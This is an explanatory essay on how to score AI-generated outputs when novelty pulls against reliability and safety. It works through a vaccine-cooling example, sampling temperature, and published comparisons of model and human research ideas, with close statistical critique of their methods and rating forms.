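# Scoring AI-generated outputs when novelty conflicts with reliability or safety

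## What novelty, reliability and safety mean, and why they conflict

Scoring an AI-generated output, such as a research idea, design, answer, molecule or text, means marking it on stated criteria so that someone can compare it with other outputs and decide what to do with it. The marks may come from people, a formula or another language model. Ranking two outputs is hard when the more novel one is also more likely to fail or cause harm.

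Suppose a rural clinic asks a language model how to keep its vaccines between 2 and 8 °C through a three-day power cut. One answer, which health workers know well, is to pack them in an insulated box with ice packs that have begun to melt, and to fetch fresh packs each morning from a town that still has power. Another is to use a box with a lining that melts at 5 °C and a roof panel that refreezes the lining every night by losing heat to the clear sky. Nobody at the clinic has heard of this method, and it may not work.

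A single overall score for these two answers cannot serve both a nurse who expects a power cut tomorrow and an engineer with money for twenty prototypes. The nurse should clearly take the ice packs. The engineer might reasonably prefer the roof panel, since one success there would be worth more than further confirmation that ice packs work.

### The criteria

The table defines six criteria. Its last column gives one way the roof panel could fail each criterion even if it scored well on the others.

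| Criterion | Meaning | How the roof panel could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | How far the output differs from a stated reference set | Engineers published the same design years ago |
| Usefulness | How much the output would help with the task if it worked as described | The clinic's refrigerator already stays cold for three days without power |
| Feasibility | Whether someone can carry it out with the means available | No supplier within reach sells the lining |
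| Soundness | Whether the reasoning and method are free of serious error | The heat calculation leaves out humidity, and a dry climate hides the mistake |
| Reliability | How often outputs of this kind are correct or work in use | The lining fails to refreeze on one night in ten |
| Safety | How unlikely the output is to cause serious harm, in use or when it fails | Failures are rare but invisible, and children receive vaccine that no longer protects them |

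Rating novelty requires a reference set. The philosopher Margaret Boden separates ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in all of history. Newton's calculus, an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023), was new to Newton whether or not Leibniz developed it first. Anyone who scores outputs in bulk also has to consider the rest of the batch. The roof panel could be new to the nurse, unique among fifty answers from the same model, and twenty years old in the engineering journals. Raters who have different sets in mind will give different marks even when they agree on every fact. Benchmarks also differ in what they measure. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of tests for AI research systems, points out that some score an idea by its match to a published paper and others by an expert's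 impression of newness. One method in the survey makes the reference set explicit by retrieving earlier papers and judging the idea against the ten closest.

Feasibility and reliability are easy to confuse, especially for software, where a program that runs can seem to work. The survey cites a benchmark of 102 data-analysis tasks taken from scientific work. With three tries at each task, one version of the Claude model produced a program that ran in 92.2% of cases and a program that did the job in 32.4%. Reliability is also a rate, so it belongs to a kind of output rather than a single one. Ice packs have a track record, but a roof panel that exists only as a paragraph of text does not, so a rater has to use the record of something else, perhaps other cooling devices or other ideas by the same model. The choice can change the score a great deal.

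A useful output can still be unsafe. Philosophers have argued over creative torture devices and creative accounting that cheats investors, which are new and do what their makers want. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Berys Gaut answers that a creative thing need only be good of its kind. A rater who takes "useful" in that sense could give a new poison full marks, and making the poison more reliable would make it more dangerous. Familiar outputs can be dangerous too. For example, ice packs straight from the freezer can freeze and ruin some vaccines.

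### Originality, effectiveness and surprise

Most psychologists define creativity as being both original and effective. Runco and Jaeger trace the history of this definition in *The Standard Definition of Creativity* (2012), which is still the most-cited paper in its journal, according to Kim and Runco's *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity*. Turning the definition into a scoring rule has proved much harder than agreeing on it.

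The definition includes effectiveness because originality alone is easy to achieve. Kant remarked that nonsense can be original. *Criterial Problems in Creative Cognition Research* repeats the psychologist Sarnoff Mednick's example that 7,363,474 is an original answer to "How much is 12 + 12?"

A scheme that rewarded novelty alone would rank a random word generator above every language model tested in *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle, 2026). The study gave a range of current models the Divergent Association Task, a creativity test that asks people for ten nouns as different from one another as possible and scores them by the average distance in meaning between the words. It collected 500 responses per model at each of several settings and compared them with 500 sets of nouns drawn at random from a dictionary database. No family of models beat the random words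 at any setting. In a second version of the task, every noun also had to relate to a cue word. The random lists were still the most novel, but they were the least related to the cue. Smaller models tended to give more varied words and larger ones more fitting words, and no family did best on both.

In *Taking the U.S. Patent Office Criteria Seriously*, the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton (2012) argued that a creative idea must also be surprising. He adapted this requirement from American patent law, under which an invention must be new, useful and not obvious to a person with ordinary skill in the field. He defined creativity as C = N × U × S, where novelty, utility and surprise each run from 0 to 1, so an idea that scores zero on any of them has no creativity. The answer to a routine multiplication scores zero because it is neither new nor surprising, though it is useful. The "word salad"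 of some psychotic speech also scores zero because it is useless, despite being new and surprising.

Simonton's best case for separating surprise from novelty comes from physics. An experiment in the 1880s failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that physicists then believed carried light. The Lorentz–Fitzgerald contraction and Einstein's special relativity both explain the result with equivalent equations, so Simonton counts them as equally novel and equally useful. But he rates relativity as more creative because Einstein discarded some central premises of classical physics, while the contraction was an adjustment within it. The same distinction applies to AI outputs. A model can produce a combination that nobody has published but that any specialist would have reached in an afternoon, and reviewers who score only novelty will overrate it.

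Neither definition includes safety. Anyone who borrows a creativity scale to score AI outputs has to add it separately.

### Why marks for novelty and reliability can move in opposite directions

Novel outputs do not always score lower on reliability. In a 2024 study by Si and colleagues, experts rated AI-generated research ideas as more novel than human ones, with no significant difference in feasibility. When more novel outputs do score lower on reliability, three different mechanisms can be the cause.

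Unfamiliar outputs may fail more often. People kept using ice packs because they worked, but they have not yet weeded out the bad roof panels. Language models also make more errors where their training text is thin. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, cite results in which factual accuracy was above 90% for the most-viewed subjects on Wikipedia and below 40% for obscure ones. But rare questions are not quite the same as new ideas, and some of this evidence comes from GPT-4, which is now an old model. The evidence on new ideas is less clear. In seven machine-learning research competitions covered by Zhang and colleagues, the correlation between a method's novelty rating and its measured effectiveness was close to zero (−0.06).

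Raters may also mark an output down because they know too little about it. Someone rating the ice packs can remember cases, but someone rating the roof panel has only the text, so a low mark may reflect the rater's ignorance more than the panel's defects. In *Creative Outcome as Implausible Utility*, Tsao, Ting and Johnson (2019) define a creative result partly by surprise, which they measure by how far an idea's perceived utility changes. If they are right, the outputs we could learn most from will often look poor before anyone tries them. *Criterial Problems in Creative Cognition Research* gives a slower example from art, which it takes from the psychologist Robert Weisberg. Van Gogh died poor and unknown in 1890, while Ernest Meissonier was winning prizes at the Paris Salon, and their reputations have since reversed. Still, marking down an unfamiliar output is not always a mistake. If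 one in ten unfamiliar cooling designs works, then 10% is a fair estimate of the chance that a design will work when the rater knows nothing else about it.

The remaining mechanism can make novelty and reliability appear to conflict even when they are unrelated. Suppose 100 outputs are split evenly into four groups: new and reliable, new and unreliable, familiar and reliable, and familiar and unreliable. If someone discards the 25 that are familiar and unreliable, half of the 50 new outputs are reliable, but all 25 remaining familiar ones are. The correlation between novelty and reliability has gone from zero to −0.5, though no output has changed. Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox, and it can arise whenever a person or program screens outputs before raters see them.

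One experiment can distinguish novelty, reliability and safety. Researchers would draw a random sample of outputs before any screening, have raters score them, and then carry out every one, including those that look hopeless.

- If measured success falls as novelty rises across the whole sample, unfamiliar outputs do fail more.
- To detect missing evidence, supply some. Give raters a week of temperature logs for every design, old and new, and see whether the marks of the new designs that work rise to meet those of the familiar designs that work. Whether the original discount was too steep is a matter of counting: if new designs that raters gave a 20% chance turn out to work half the time, the raters were too harsh.
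- For selection, recompute the correlation using only the outputs that would have passed the screen. If the negative relation appears or deepens there, the screen is producing it.

More than one of these causes may affect the same batch, and each needs a different remedy. Giving raters more evidence won't fix designs that really fail, and even careful re-rating can't reveal a selection effect once the rejected designs are no longer available.

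### Does sampling force a choice between creativity and accuracy?

Some researchers place the conflict inside the language model. A model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It computes a score z for every candidate token, then converts the scores to probabilities using a setting called temperature, T. Each candidate's probability is exp(z/T) divided by the sum of exp(z/T) over all candidates. If two candidates have scores of 2 and 0, the model picks the less likely one about 2% of the time at T = 0.5, 12% at T = 1 and 27% at T = 2. Raising the temperature makes the text more varied because the model picks unlikely tokens more often.

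Mohsin and colleagues conclude that creativity and factuality are "fundamentally at odds". They write the trade-off as A + αC = κ, where A is accuracy, C is creativity, α is a positive weight and κ is the model's total capacity. Under that equation, any gain in creativity reduces accuracy. But they assume this negative relation rather than derive it. More importantly, they accept that varied sampling need not reduce correctness where many continuations are valid, as in fiction. An unlikely next word after "The capital of Australia is" will probably be wrong, but one after "Name a prime number below 100:" may well be another prime.

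When questions have one right answer, more variety can come with lower accuracy. *p-less Sampling* (2025) reports this pattern at high temperatures on a set of science questions. However, how much accuracy fell as variety rose depended on the rule for choosing tokens, and the paper's own rule gave higher accuracy at the same level of variety. The model in that comparison was Llama 2 7B, which is small and now old. On another single-answer set, *Auxiliary-Hyperparameter-Free Sampling* (2025) found variety already above 93% at a temperature of 0.5. Higher temperatures lowered accuracy and added almost no variety. The paper's variety measure only counts repeated phrases, so it doesn't directly measure the variety of ideas.

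The errors also cluster at a few sensitive positions in the output. In *Control the Temperature*, Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues (2025) traced the accuracy models lose on mathematics at high temperature to wrong tokens at these positions. They trained a small classifier to spot them, then took the most likely token there and sampled freely elsewhere. This gave a better balance of quality and variety.

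Within the ordinary range, temperature may have little effect on factual recall. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) compared T = 0 with T = 1 for four open models on 1,094 questions about little-known facts. The share of complete answers changed by less than half a percentage point in every model. One model gave complete answers to about 16% of the questions at either setting, so nearly all its failures occurred even without randomness. Temperature doesn't reliably control novelty either. In the word test by Nakajima and colleagues, raising it increased novelty in some model families and reduced it in others.

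The better test for a built-in trade-off between accuracy and variety uses questions with many correct answers and measures variety only among the correct ones, because a batch of bad answers can also be very diverse. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) measures how likely two correct answers to the same problem are to use different kinds of solution. Across GPT-5.6 Sol and several sizes of Qwen2.5, neither accuracy nor model size reliably predicted this likelihood. A built-in trade-off should have made it lower for the more accurate models.

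Models can be correct but narrow. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models asked for proofs often produced a single strategy where mathematicians know many, and that many valid answers never came from any model in the study. Omitting those answers does not improve accuracy.

Models can recover some of that variety without a higher temperature. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) had models reason in a mixture of languages, and at a temperature of 1.0 their outputs were about as diverse as those from English reasoning at 2.0. Asking for a list also works. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tested models on simple questions with many valid answers, and a single response covered 6% of those answers. When the prompt asked for up to 100 answers, coverage was above 92% for both GPT-4o and a Llama model with 8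 billion parameters. Coverage counts only correct answers, so users still have to check the list for wrong ones.

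## Comparing model outputs with human outputs

Suppose the clinic's engineer wants to know whether a language model or the local nurses have better ideas for keeping vaccines cold. She gives ten nurses 15 minutes to come up with one design each, asks the model for five hundred designs and keeps the ten that look best, then asks a colleague to score all twenty. The model will probably win, but she will have learned very little, because the nurses were short of time, nobody picked out the best of their ideas, and the colleague could guess from the prose which designs the model wrote.

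Published comparisons have the same problems, and their results differ on whether model or human outputs are more novel. Much of the difference comes from how researchers set up the comparisons.

### Setting up a fair comparison

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared research ideas from the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with ideas from 49 natural language processing researchers. Because the model is old, the scores are weak evidence about current models, but the study's design is still worth copying.

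If the model and the human writers each pick their own topics, reviewers may end up judging the choice of topic, because a model might drift towards safe subjects that experts find dull. Si and colleagues fixed seven topics within research on prompting, which means finding better ways to instruct a language model. Each human writer chose one, so they could work on what they knew, and the model then produced an idea on the same topic. Both sides therefore had the same number of ideas on each topic, such as eleven on factuality and four on bias.

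Both sides also filled in the same template, with a problem statement, a motivation, a method, a step-by-step experiment plan, test cases and a fallback plan. A shared template keeps either side from losing marks for leaving out details it wasn't told to include. The AI ideas were still longer, averaging 1,186 words against 902 for the human ones, and a longer plan may look more thorough than it is.

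Writing style can reveal whether a person or an AI wrote a proposal, so Si and colleagues had a language model rewrite every proposal in one style. In a small test, experts trying to tell the rewritten AI ideas from the human ones were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Rewriting can also change the content, so the first author checked every human proposal for changes. However, he had predicted that the AI would win, while his two co-authors expected no difference. It would have been better to use a checker who had made no prediction.

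Heavier rewriting hides more of the differences between ideas. In *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 paraphrase every idea in about 100 words and remove jargon and invented brand names. This stops differences in length from affecting the scores, but it can also hide weaknesses. Reviewers in the study by Si and colleagues often complained that AI ideas were vague about implementation, and a 100-word paraphrase leaves little room for that detail in any idea. GPT-4.1 was also one of the competitors, and it may have presented its own ideas better than the others.

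Reviewers must not know whether a person or a model produced what they mark, and each should see both human and AI outputs. Otherwise a harsh reviewer who saw only human ideas would lower the human average. Si and colleagues gave every reviewer at least one human idea and one AI idea, drawn at random within the reviewer's topics. No one reviewed their own ideas (24 of the 79 reviewers had also written one) or ideas by people at the same institution. Each idea had two to four reviewers.

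### Who chose the outputs, and from how many?

A report comparing human and model outputs should state how many outputs each side produced and who or what picked the ones that reviewers saw. In the 2024 study, the two sides differed a lot in these respects.

Each human writer submitted one idea within ten days and received $300, with a $1,000 bonus for the five best. They spent 5.5 hours on average. Of the 49 writers, 37 came up with their idea on the spot. On average, the writers ranked their idea in the top 43% of their own past ideas, which is close to the middle.

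The study compared people's ordinary ideas with ideas the model had shortlisted. The model wrote 4,000 short seed ideas per topic, and a program compared their meanings numerically and removed near-duplicates, leaving only about 200 per topic. The same model then judged the remaining ideas in pairs over five rounds, and those with the most wins went to the reviewers. Across seven topics, reviewers saw 49 of about 1,400 distinct ideas, roughly the top 3.5% by the model's own ranking.

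As a rough calculation, suppose the novelty marks of those 1,400 ideas would have followed a bell curve. The top 3.5% would then average about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean, which is how much a perfect ranker would add. A ranker whose order has a correlation of r with the reviewers' marks would add about 2.2 × r. The AI ideas that reached reviewers led the human ones in novelty by about 0.55 standard deviations, so a ranker with a correlation of only 0.25 could have produced the entire lead, even if the model's average idea were no more novel than a human's.

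It is unclear whether the ranker was that good. Given pairs of real conference submissions, it picked the accepted paper over the rejected one 71.4% of the time. But when it compared the study's own best-reviewed and worst-reviewed ideas, its choices matched the reviewers' scores only 53.3% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Selection may account for all of the lead or almost none of it. Sending reviewers a random sample of the unranked ideas as well would have answered the question and required only some extra reviews.

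Si and colleagues included a third group of 49 ideas, which the first author picked by hand from the model's output. Only 17 of them were also in the model's selection. The hand-picked ideas averaged 5.34 overall on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 4.85 for those the model picked. Because the same model generated both sets, the difference of about half a point came from who selected the ideas.

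### What reviewers thought of the 2024 ideas

The 79 reviewers, most of them PhD students and postdoctoral researchers, wrote 298 reviews and spent about half an hour on each. They scored novelty, excitement, feasibility, expected effectiveness and overall quality. AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty, compared with 4.84 for human ideas. Human ideas scored slightly higher for feasibility, at 6.61 compared with 6.34, but the difference was not statistically significant.

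Confidence in such gaps depends on what counts as one observation. If forty people mark the same two cooling boxes, one designed by a nurse and one by the model, the engineer has eighty marks but only one design from each side. Si and colleagues ran the test three ways, counting each review as one observation, then each idea (averaging its reviews), then each reviewer (taking the difference between the marks that person gave to the two sides). The table gives the AI average minus the human average for the ideas the model selected. The p-value is the chance of a gap at least that large if there were no real difference, corrected for multiple comparisons.

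| Score | Counting reviews (109 AI, 119 human) | Counting ideas (49 and 49) | Counting reviewers (70) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | +0.80 (p < 0.01) | +0.76 (p = 0.03) | +0.94 (p < 0.01) |
| Excitement | +0.64 (p = 0.04) | +0.62 (p = 0.08) | +0.73 (p = 0.01) |
| Feasibility | −0.27 (p = 1.00) | −0.23 (p = 1.00) | −0.29 (p = 0.36) |
| Expected effectiveness | +0.34 (p = 0.67) | +0.38 (p = 0.58) | +0.42 (p = 0.16) |
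| Overall | +0.17 (p = 1.00) | +0.14 (p = 1.00) | +0.24 (p = 0.36) |

The difference in novelty is statistically significant whichever unit of analysis is used, but the difference in excitement is not significant when the unit is the idea. The idea is the safest single choice for a claim about what a model can produce, because anyone who repeated the study would draw new ideas. Using the reviewer as the unit addresses a different problem, that some people mark more generously than others. A mixed-effects model is better than choosing between them because it estimates both kinds of variation together, and Si and colleagues report that theirs supported the same conclusion.

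With ideas as the unit of analysis, the 95% interval for the feasibility gap runs from about −0.8 to +0.3. The gap is not statistically significant, but the AI ideas could still be about 0.8 points less feasible than the human ideas.

The overall scores correlated most strongly with excitement (0.854), followed by novelty (0.725) and expected effectiveness (0.642), and barely correlated with feasibility (0.097). Estimating how much weight raters gave each criterion would take more than these correlations. Still, if a team publishes only the overall scores from a form like this, its results will mostly reflect excitement and novelty.

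Even so, the AI ideas' overall lead was smaller than their novelty lead would predict. Novelty and overall scores had a correlation of 0.725 and were about equally spread out, so a lead of 0.80 in novelty should come with a lead of nearly 0.6 overall. The actual lead was 0.17. Something lowered the AI ideas' overall scores, and feasibility is unlikely to be the cause because it barely affected those scores.

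The written comments suggest that soundness was the problem. Reviewers complained that AI ideas used unsuitable datasets, left out obvious comparisons and rested on assumptions that were unlikely to hold. One plan had a step called "Constellation Formation", and the reviewer could not see how to compute the weighted sum it required. The form had no separate score for soundness, so reviewers could only record these faults in the comments or the overall mark. They criticized human ideas instead for being small steps from known work. One reviewer wrote: "I don't think this will be a groundbreaking finding, but it will probably work."

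### Why other studies reach different answers

In *The Crowdless Future?*, Boussioux, Lane and colleagues (2024) compared human and GPT-4 business ideas for the circular economy, which aims to reuse materials instead of throwing them away. The human ideas came from an open contest. GPT-4 answered the same call from prompts the researchers designed, producing what they call human-AI solutions. Three hundred evaluators each judged 13 of 234 solutions. The human crowd's solutions were more novel, both on average and among the most novel, but the human-AI solutions had higher financial and environmental value and higher overall quality.

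The evidence that humans lead in novelty is weaker than the evidence that GPT-4 leads in value. In the 2023 working-paper version, Boussioux and colleagues report average novelty ratings of 3.51 for 54 human solutions and 3.39 for 180 GPT-4 solutions. The p-value for that gap is 0.116 when each solution counts once, and below 0.001 when each rating counts separately. Their rating-level model allowed for differences between evaluators and between the blocks of 13 solutions, but the working paper describes no term for individual solutions, so about 17 ratings of the same solution count as separate evidence. The rating-level result therefore shows that these 54 human solutions were rated more novel on average than these 180 GPT-4 solutions, but it is weaker evidence that a new set of human solutions would be. The value gap, 3.52 for GPT-4 against 3.35 for humans, has a p-value below 0.001 with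 either method.

The novelty gap also depended on how the researchers ran the model. Half the GPT-4 solutions came from separate runs of the same prompt and averaged 3.30 for novelty. The other half came from a single run in which the researchers told the model to make each solution different from the previous ones. These averaged 3.47, which was not significantly different from the human average (p = 0.66), and their value did not drop. However, they were still about 6 percentage points less likely than human solutions to get the top novelty mark.

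Hu and colleagues found that teams of language-model agents scored about twice as high as human teams on creativity. Both worked on six problems, among them plastic waste, staff turnover and an imaginary pandemic that spreads when people say "sorry". The human teams produced 341 ideas, and the model teams, which discussed and revised their proposals, produced 4,541. Five trained raters scored novelty and usefulness, and the researchers rescaled each score from 0 to 1 and multiplied the two to get creativity. The model teams averaged 0.297 and the human teams 0.151, a gap of one and a half standard deviations (Cohen's d = 1.50). Nearly all of the gap came from novelty (0.532 for the model teams against 0.309 for the human teams, d = 1.29), while usefulness was about the same (0.583 against 0.569, d = 0.08).

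| Study | Human side | Model side | Raters | More novel | Other main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | 49 NLP researchers, one idea each, 5.5 hours on average | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, top-ranked ideas | 79 NLP researchers | Model | No significant difference in feasibility |
| Boussioux and colleagues | 54 entries from an open contest | GPT-4, 180 solutions drawn at random | 300 screened online evaluators | Humans | Model solutions more valuable |
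| Hu and colleagues | 114 teams, up to 12 minutes per problem | Teams of GPT-4.1, o3 and other models | 5 trained raters | Model | No significant difference in usefulness |

The human baselines are very different. Contest entrants had from the end of January to the middle of May 2023 to enter. The organisers encouraged real-life cases and asked on the entry form how mature each solution was, up to full commercial operation, so some entrants may have described businesses they had spent years on. Hu and colleagues recruited their teams mostly through university mailing lists, paid them £15 for about an hour, and gave them twelve minutes to agree on one answer.

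On a common scale, the model's lead in novelty is smaller in studies that gave humans more time. It is about 1.3 standard deviations against twelve-minute teams, 0.6 against researchers who spent an afternoon, and −0.3 against contest entrants. (The scale is rough, since averaging over more raters makes the same gap look larger.) But the studies that gave humans more time also used older models. The contest used GPT-4, the researchers faced Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the twelve-minute teams faced the newest models of the three studies. Either difference could produce the pattern, and three studies can't separate the two. An experiment could separate them by giving people twelve minutes and later a month on the same problems, running both an old and a new model, and using one panel of raters for everything.

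Selection explains less of these results than it might for the 2024 research ideas. Boussioux and colleagues sampled at random from both the human and AI pools, after removing 185 of the 310 human submissions as blank, incomplete or off-topic. Hu and colleagues kept nearly every idea. Their model teams could revise before submitting, but single models also beat the human teams, with average creativity scores between 0.253 and 0.306.

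The raters also judged novelty differently. Evaluators in the contest study judged how far a solution differed from existing ones. To qualify, they needed an interest in the subject and either work experience or a pass on a short knowledge test, but they may still not have known the market well enough to recognise an old idea. They also earned an extra dollar each time their quality rating matched the most common one, which rewarded them for guessing what others would think. NLP researchers could check their field's literature, and 80 of the 298 reviews linked to papers that made an idea less novel.

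Hu and colleagues told their raters to judge originality against the other solutions, about nine in ten of which came from models. If the models had kept repeating themselves, this rule should have lowered their scores. They still scored higher on originality than the human teams, which suggests that the teams often settled on the obvious answer.

The comparison also depends on the task. A research idea can repeat a published paper, but an idea about a pandemic spread by apologies has little published work to repeat. The studies also defined "useful" differently. One counted environmental and financial value, and another counted practicality, so the model's advantage in value over the contest entrants does not contradict its tie with the twelve-minute teams.

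### Did the more novel ideas look less feasible?

The correlation between novelty and feasibility in Si and colleagues' data is −0.073. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) reports a trade-off in expert ratings from the same study, with more novel ideas tending to get lower feasibility scores. A correlation so close to zero is inconsistent with a strong trade-off.

The trade-off claim rests on a scatter plot, and Yu and colleagues don't report its correlation coefficient. Their sample leaves out the hand-picked AI ideas, so the correlation may not be exactly −0.073. But a correlation of that size means that novelty accounts for about 0.5% of the variation in feasibility. With 298 reviews, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that far from zero about a fifth of the time. These figures don't justify citing the 2024 ratings as evidence of a trade-off.

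They are not good evidence against one either, because reviewers barely agreed on feasibility. Yu and colleagues split each idea's reviewers into two groups and correlated the groups' averages. The result was 0.262 for novelty and 0.123 for feasibility. Adjusted to the full number of reviewers, these become 0.415 and 0.219. Noise of this kind pulls correlations towards zero, and the textbook correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

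−0.073 / √(0.415 × 0.219) ≈ −0.24

So noise could be masking a modest trade-off. The correction is itself uncertain, because it treats −0.073 as a correlation between idea averages and because the 95% interval for the reliability of feasibility runs from −0.17 to 0.47, which includes zero. If the reliability is zero, reviewers' feasibility marks share no signal, and no formula can recover a relationship from them.

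The averages reported by Hu and colleagues suggest a trade-off between novelty and usefulness for both human and model teams, although the researchers write that human ideas tended to be either novel or useful while model teams could manage both. Creativity in their study is novelty times usefulness, so if the two were unrelated, average creativity would equal average novelty times average usefulness. For the model teams that product is 0.532 × 0.583 = 0.310, and the reported creativity is 0.297. For the human teams it is 0.176, against a reported 0.151. Reported creativity is lower than the product in both groups, which happens when novel ideas tend to be less useful. Combining these differences with the spread implied by the published confidence intervals gives a correlation of roughly −0.5 in each group, assuming the researchers multiplied each idea's average marks. The model teams had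 more ideas that were both novel and useful because their ideas were more novel on average.

In one experiment, when GPT-4.1 agents all took on the persona of the same real participant, average novelty fell from 0.541 to 0.461 and usefulness rose from 0.534 to 0.587. Overall creativity hardly changed.

Better measurement is the most likely reason that the correlation between novelty and usefulness was −0.5 in one study and near zero in another. Hu and colleagues' raters practised on 80 ideas per problem, agreed on common standards, and each marked every idea. The reliability of their averaged marks was 0.83 for novelty and 0.75 for usefulness. But training can also teach raters a shared belief that strange ideas are impractical, which would produce a negative correlation whether or not the ideas would work.

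Yu and colleagues' own experiment addresses a separate question, how originality and feasibility trade off across ways of generating ideas. They ran five procedures on 40 scientific topics, with three language models as judges. On GPT-5.4, the procedure from the 2024 study, run without its ranking step, scored highest on originality (7.16 out of 10) and lowest on feasibility (4.37). The AI Scientist, another of the five, scored lowest on originality (4.69) and highest on feasibility (7.90). The correlation between the five procedures' average originality and feasibility scores works out at −0.94. On GLM-5.2 it is only −0.25, because plain prompting scored badly on both.

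Some of this comes from the kind of work proposed. Three annotators labelled a sample of the ideas. All 24 from the 2024 procedure proposed a new method, while most of The AI Scientist's proposed a study or a resource such as a dataset. Collecting a dataset may look easier than making an untested method work.

The experiment also shows that a comparison between AI and humans means little without a description of the procedure. GPT-5.4's originality score varied by about two and a half points depending on how the researchers prompted it and organised its work.

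In *Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines*, Saraogi, Singhee and Kumar (2026) report a weak positive correlation (0.23) between novelty and feasibility and conclude that creativity need not reduce practicality. With only 30 ratings from six experts on five proposals, a correlation of that size could easily be due to chance. The study also had no human ideas for comparison.

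### Novel ideas that someone has already published

A reviewer can give an idea a high novelty mark because it is new, or because the reviewer hasn't read the paper it repeats. Gupta and Pruthi (2025) examined this problem in AI-generated research. Saraogi and colleagues, summarising that study, report that models reproduce the methods of existing papers under new terms and in a different order, and that conventional plagiarism detectors miss the copying. They call this "smart plagiarism".

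If the pattern is common, vocabulary could explain some of the novelty lead in the 2024 study. A step called "Constellation Formation" sounds newer than a weighted average, and reviewers who spend half an hour per review have limited time to search for the same method under a plainer name. Hu and colleagues removed invented names before rating and still found a large gap, so vocabulary is a poor explanation for their result. However, their raters judged originality against the other solutions, so the result doesn't show whether the ideas overlap with published work.

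In a partial reply to Gupta and Pruthi, Saraogi and colleagues argue that copying is mainly a weakness of single prompts, and that systems which break a problem into parts, search the literature and criticise their own drafts should copy less. In their test, two such systems averaged 4.17 out of 5 for novelty, while a simpler loop of drafting and self-criticism averaged 2.17. But they relied on experts' novelty scores and did not search for matching papers, so their results don't rule out the overlap that Gupta and Pruthi say experts can miss.

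A better check gives the judge earlier papers to compare with the idea. Yu and colleagues turned each idea into an abstract of about 250 words, searched a database of papers for up to eleven rounds, and kept the ten most relevant. Three language models then rated from 0 to 10 how much of the proposed method those papers had already applied to the same task. The novelty score is 10 minus that rating.

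On GPT-5.4, judges working from memory scored plain prompting above The AI Scientist for originality, 6.38 to 4.69. When judges could see the relevant papers, the order reversed, with The AI Scientist at 5.81 and plain prompting at 5.36. The two scores don't measure quite the same thing, because the second covers only methods and The AI Scientist's ideas often weren't methods. Still, the reversal is what one would expect if some of the plain-prompting ideas only sounded new. A search that finds no match doesn't prove novelty either, and Yu and colleagues excluded ideas with no relevant papers instead of giving them full marks.

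A check for overlap with existing work should include the human ideas as well as the model's. Reviewers in the 2024 study often described human ideas as existing techniques applied to a new problem, so the human overlap rate is unlikely to be zero and is needed as a baseline for the model's rate.

Even a close match doesn't show whether the model copied the paper or arrived at the same idea independently. Dates can help, because a model cannot have copied a paper that nobody had yet released. In July 2024, Si and colleagues generated and stored AI ideas on 23 topics from the call for papers of EMNLP, an NLP conference that would release its accepted papers that October. They planned to count how many of the stored ideas appeared among those papers. Researchers often post drafts online months before a conference accepts them, so the count would also need the date each paper's first draft was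 posted.

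## Writing the rating form

The wording of a rating form can determine which outputs score highest. Li, Yang and colleagues (*Tree-of-Ideas*, 2026) had five AI researchers score ideas from six automated methods on a 10-point scale. Three of the methods illustrate the problem. Tree-of-Ideas compares several branches of the literature before proposing ideas, CoI-Agent follows a single chain of papers, and The AI Scientist drafts ideas and then evaluates them itself.

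| Method | Novelty | Feasibility | Expected effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-of-Ideas | 6.78 | 6.28 | 6.50 |
| CoI-Agent | 6.55 | 6.55 | 7.00 |
| The AI Scientist | 5.94 | 6.56 | 6.22 |

Tree-of-Ideas scores highest on novelty, CoI-Agent on effectiveness, and The AI Scientist on feasibility, though its 0.01 lead there is too small to matter. Li and colleagues give no margins of error for these averages, so the larger gaps may also be noise. Still, a team using these scores to choose a method would choose differently depending on which criterion the form asked about.

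The wording can also create a conflict between two criteria. *More Than Can Be Said* (Yu and Qiu, 2026) describes a system that looks for a hidden assumption in a research problem and breaks it. Two language models rated its proposals from 1 to 5, scoring them higher than a plain prompt's on novelty (4.25 to 3.67) but lower on feasibility (3.09 to 3.44). Yu and Qiu interpret this as a trade-off. But their novelty question gives credit for broken assumptions, while their feasibility scale gives a 2 to proposals that depend on many unvalidated assumptions. A proposal that replaces an accepted assumption with an untested one will therefore tend to score higher on novelty and lower on feasibility, whether or not it would work.

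### What "feasible" means on different forms

Researchers use "feasible" to mean different things. *Agentic-Ideation* (Zhao, Kong and colleagues, 2026) defines it as technical soundness and likelihood of success. Yu and Qiu tell their judges to consider only whether the technology allows the idea, and to ignore budget and computing power. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked scientists how easily they could design an experiment to test a hypothesis. Si and colleagues asked whether a typical computer-science PhD student could carry out the idea in one or two months.

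The roof panel for the clinic's vaccine box would do well on some of these forms and badly on others.

| Meaning of "feasible" | Where it appears | How the roof panel might score |
|---|---|---|
| Likely to succeed | Zhao and colleagues | Low, because the engineer expects most prototypes to fail |
| Makes no unreasonable assumptions | Scale descriptions in Zhao and colleagues and in Yu and Qiu | Low, because the design assumes a clear sky every night |
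| Technically possible, whatever the budget | Yu and Qiu | High, because the materials exist |
| Testable | Bao and colleagues | High, because a thermometer in the box would settle the matter |
| Possible with the people, time and money available | Si and colleagues | Low for the nurse, high for the engineer |

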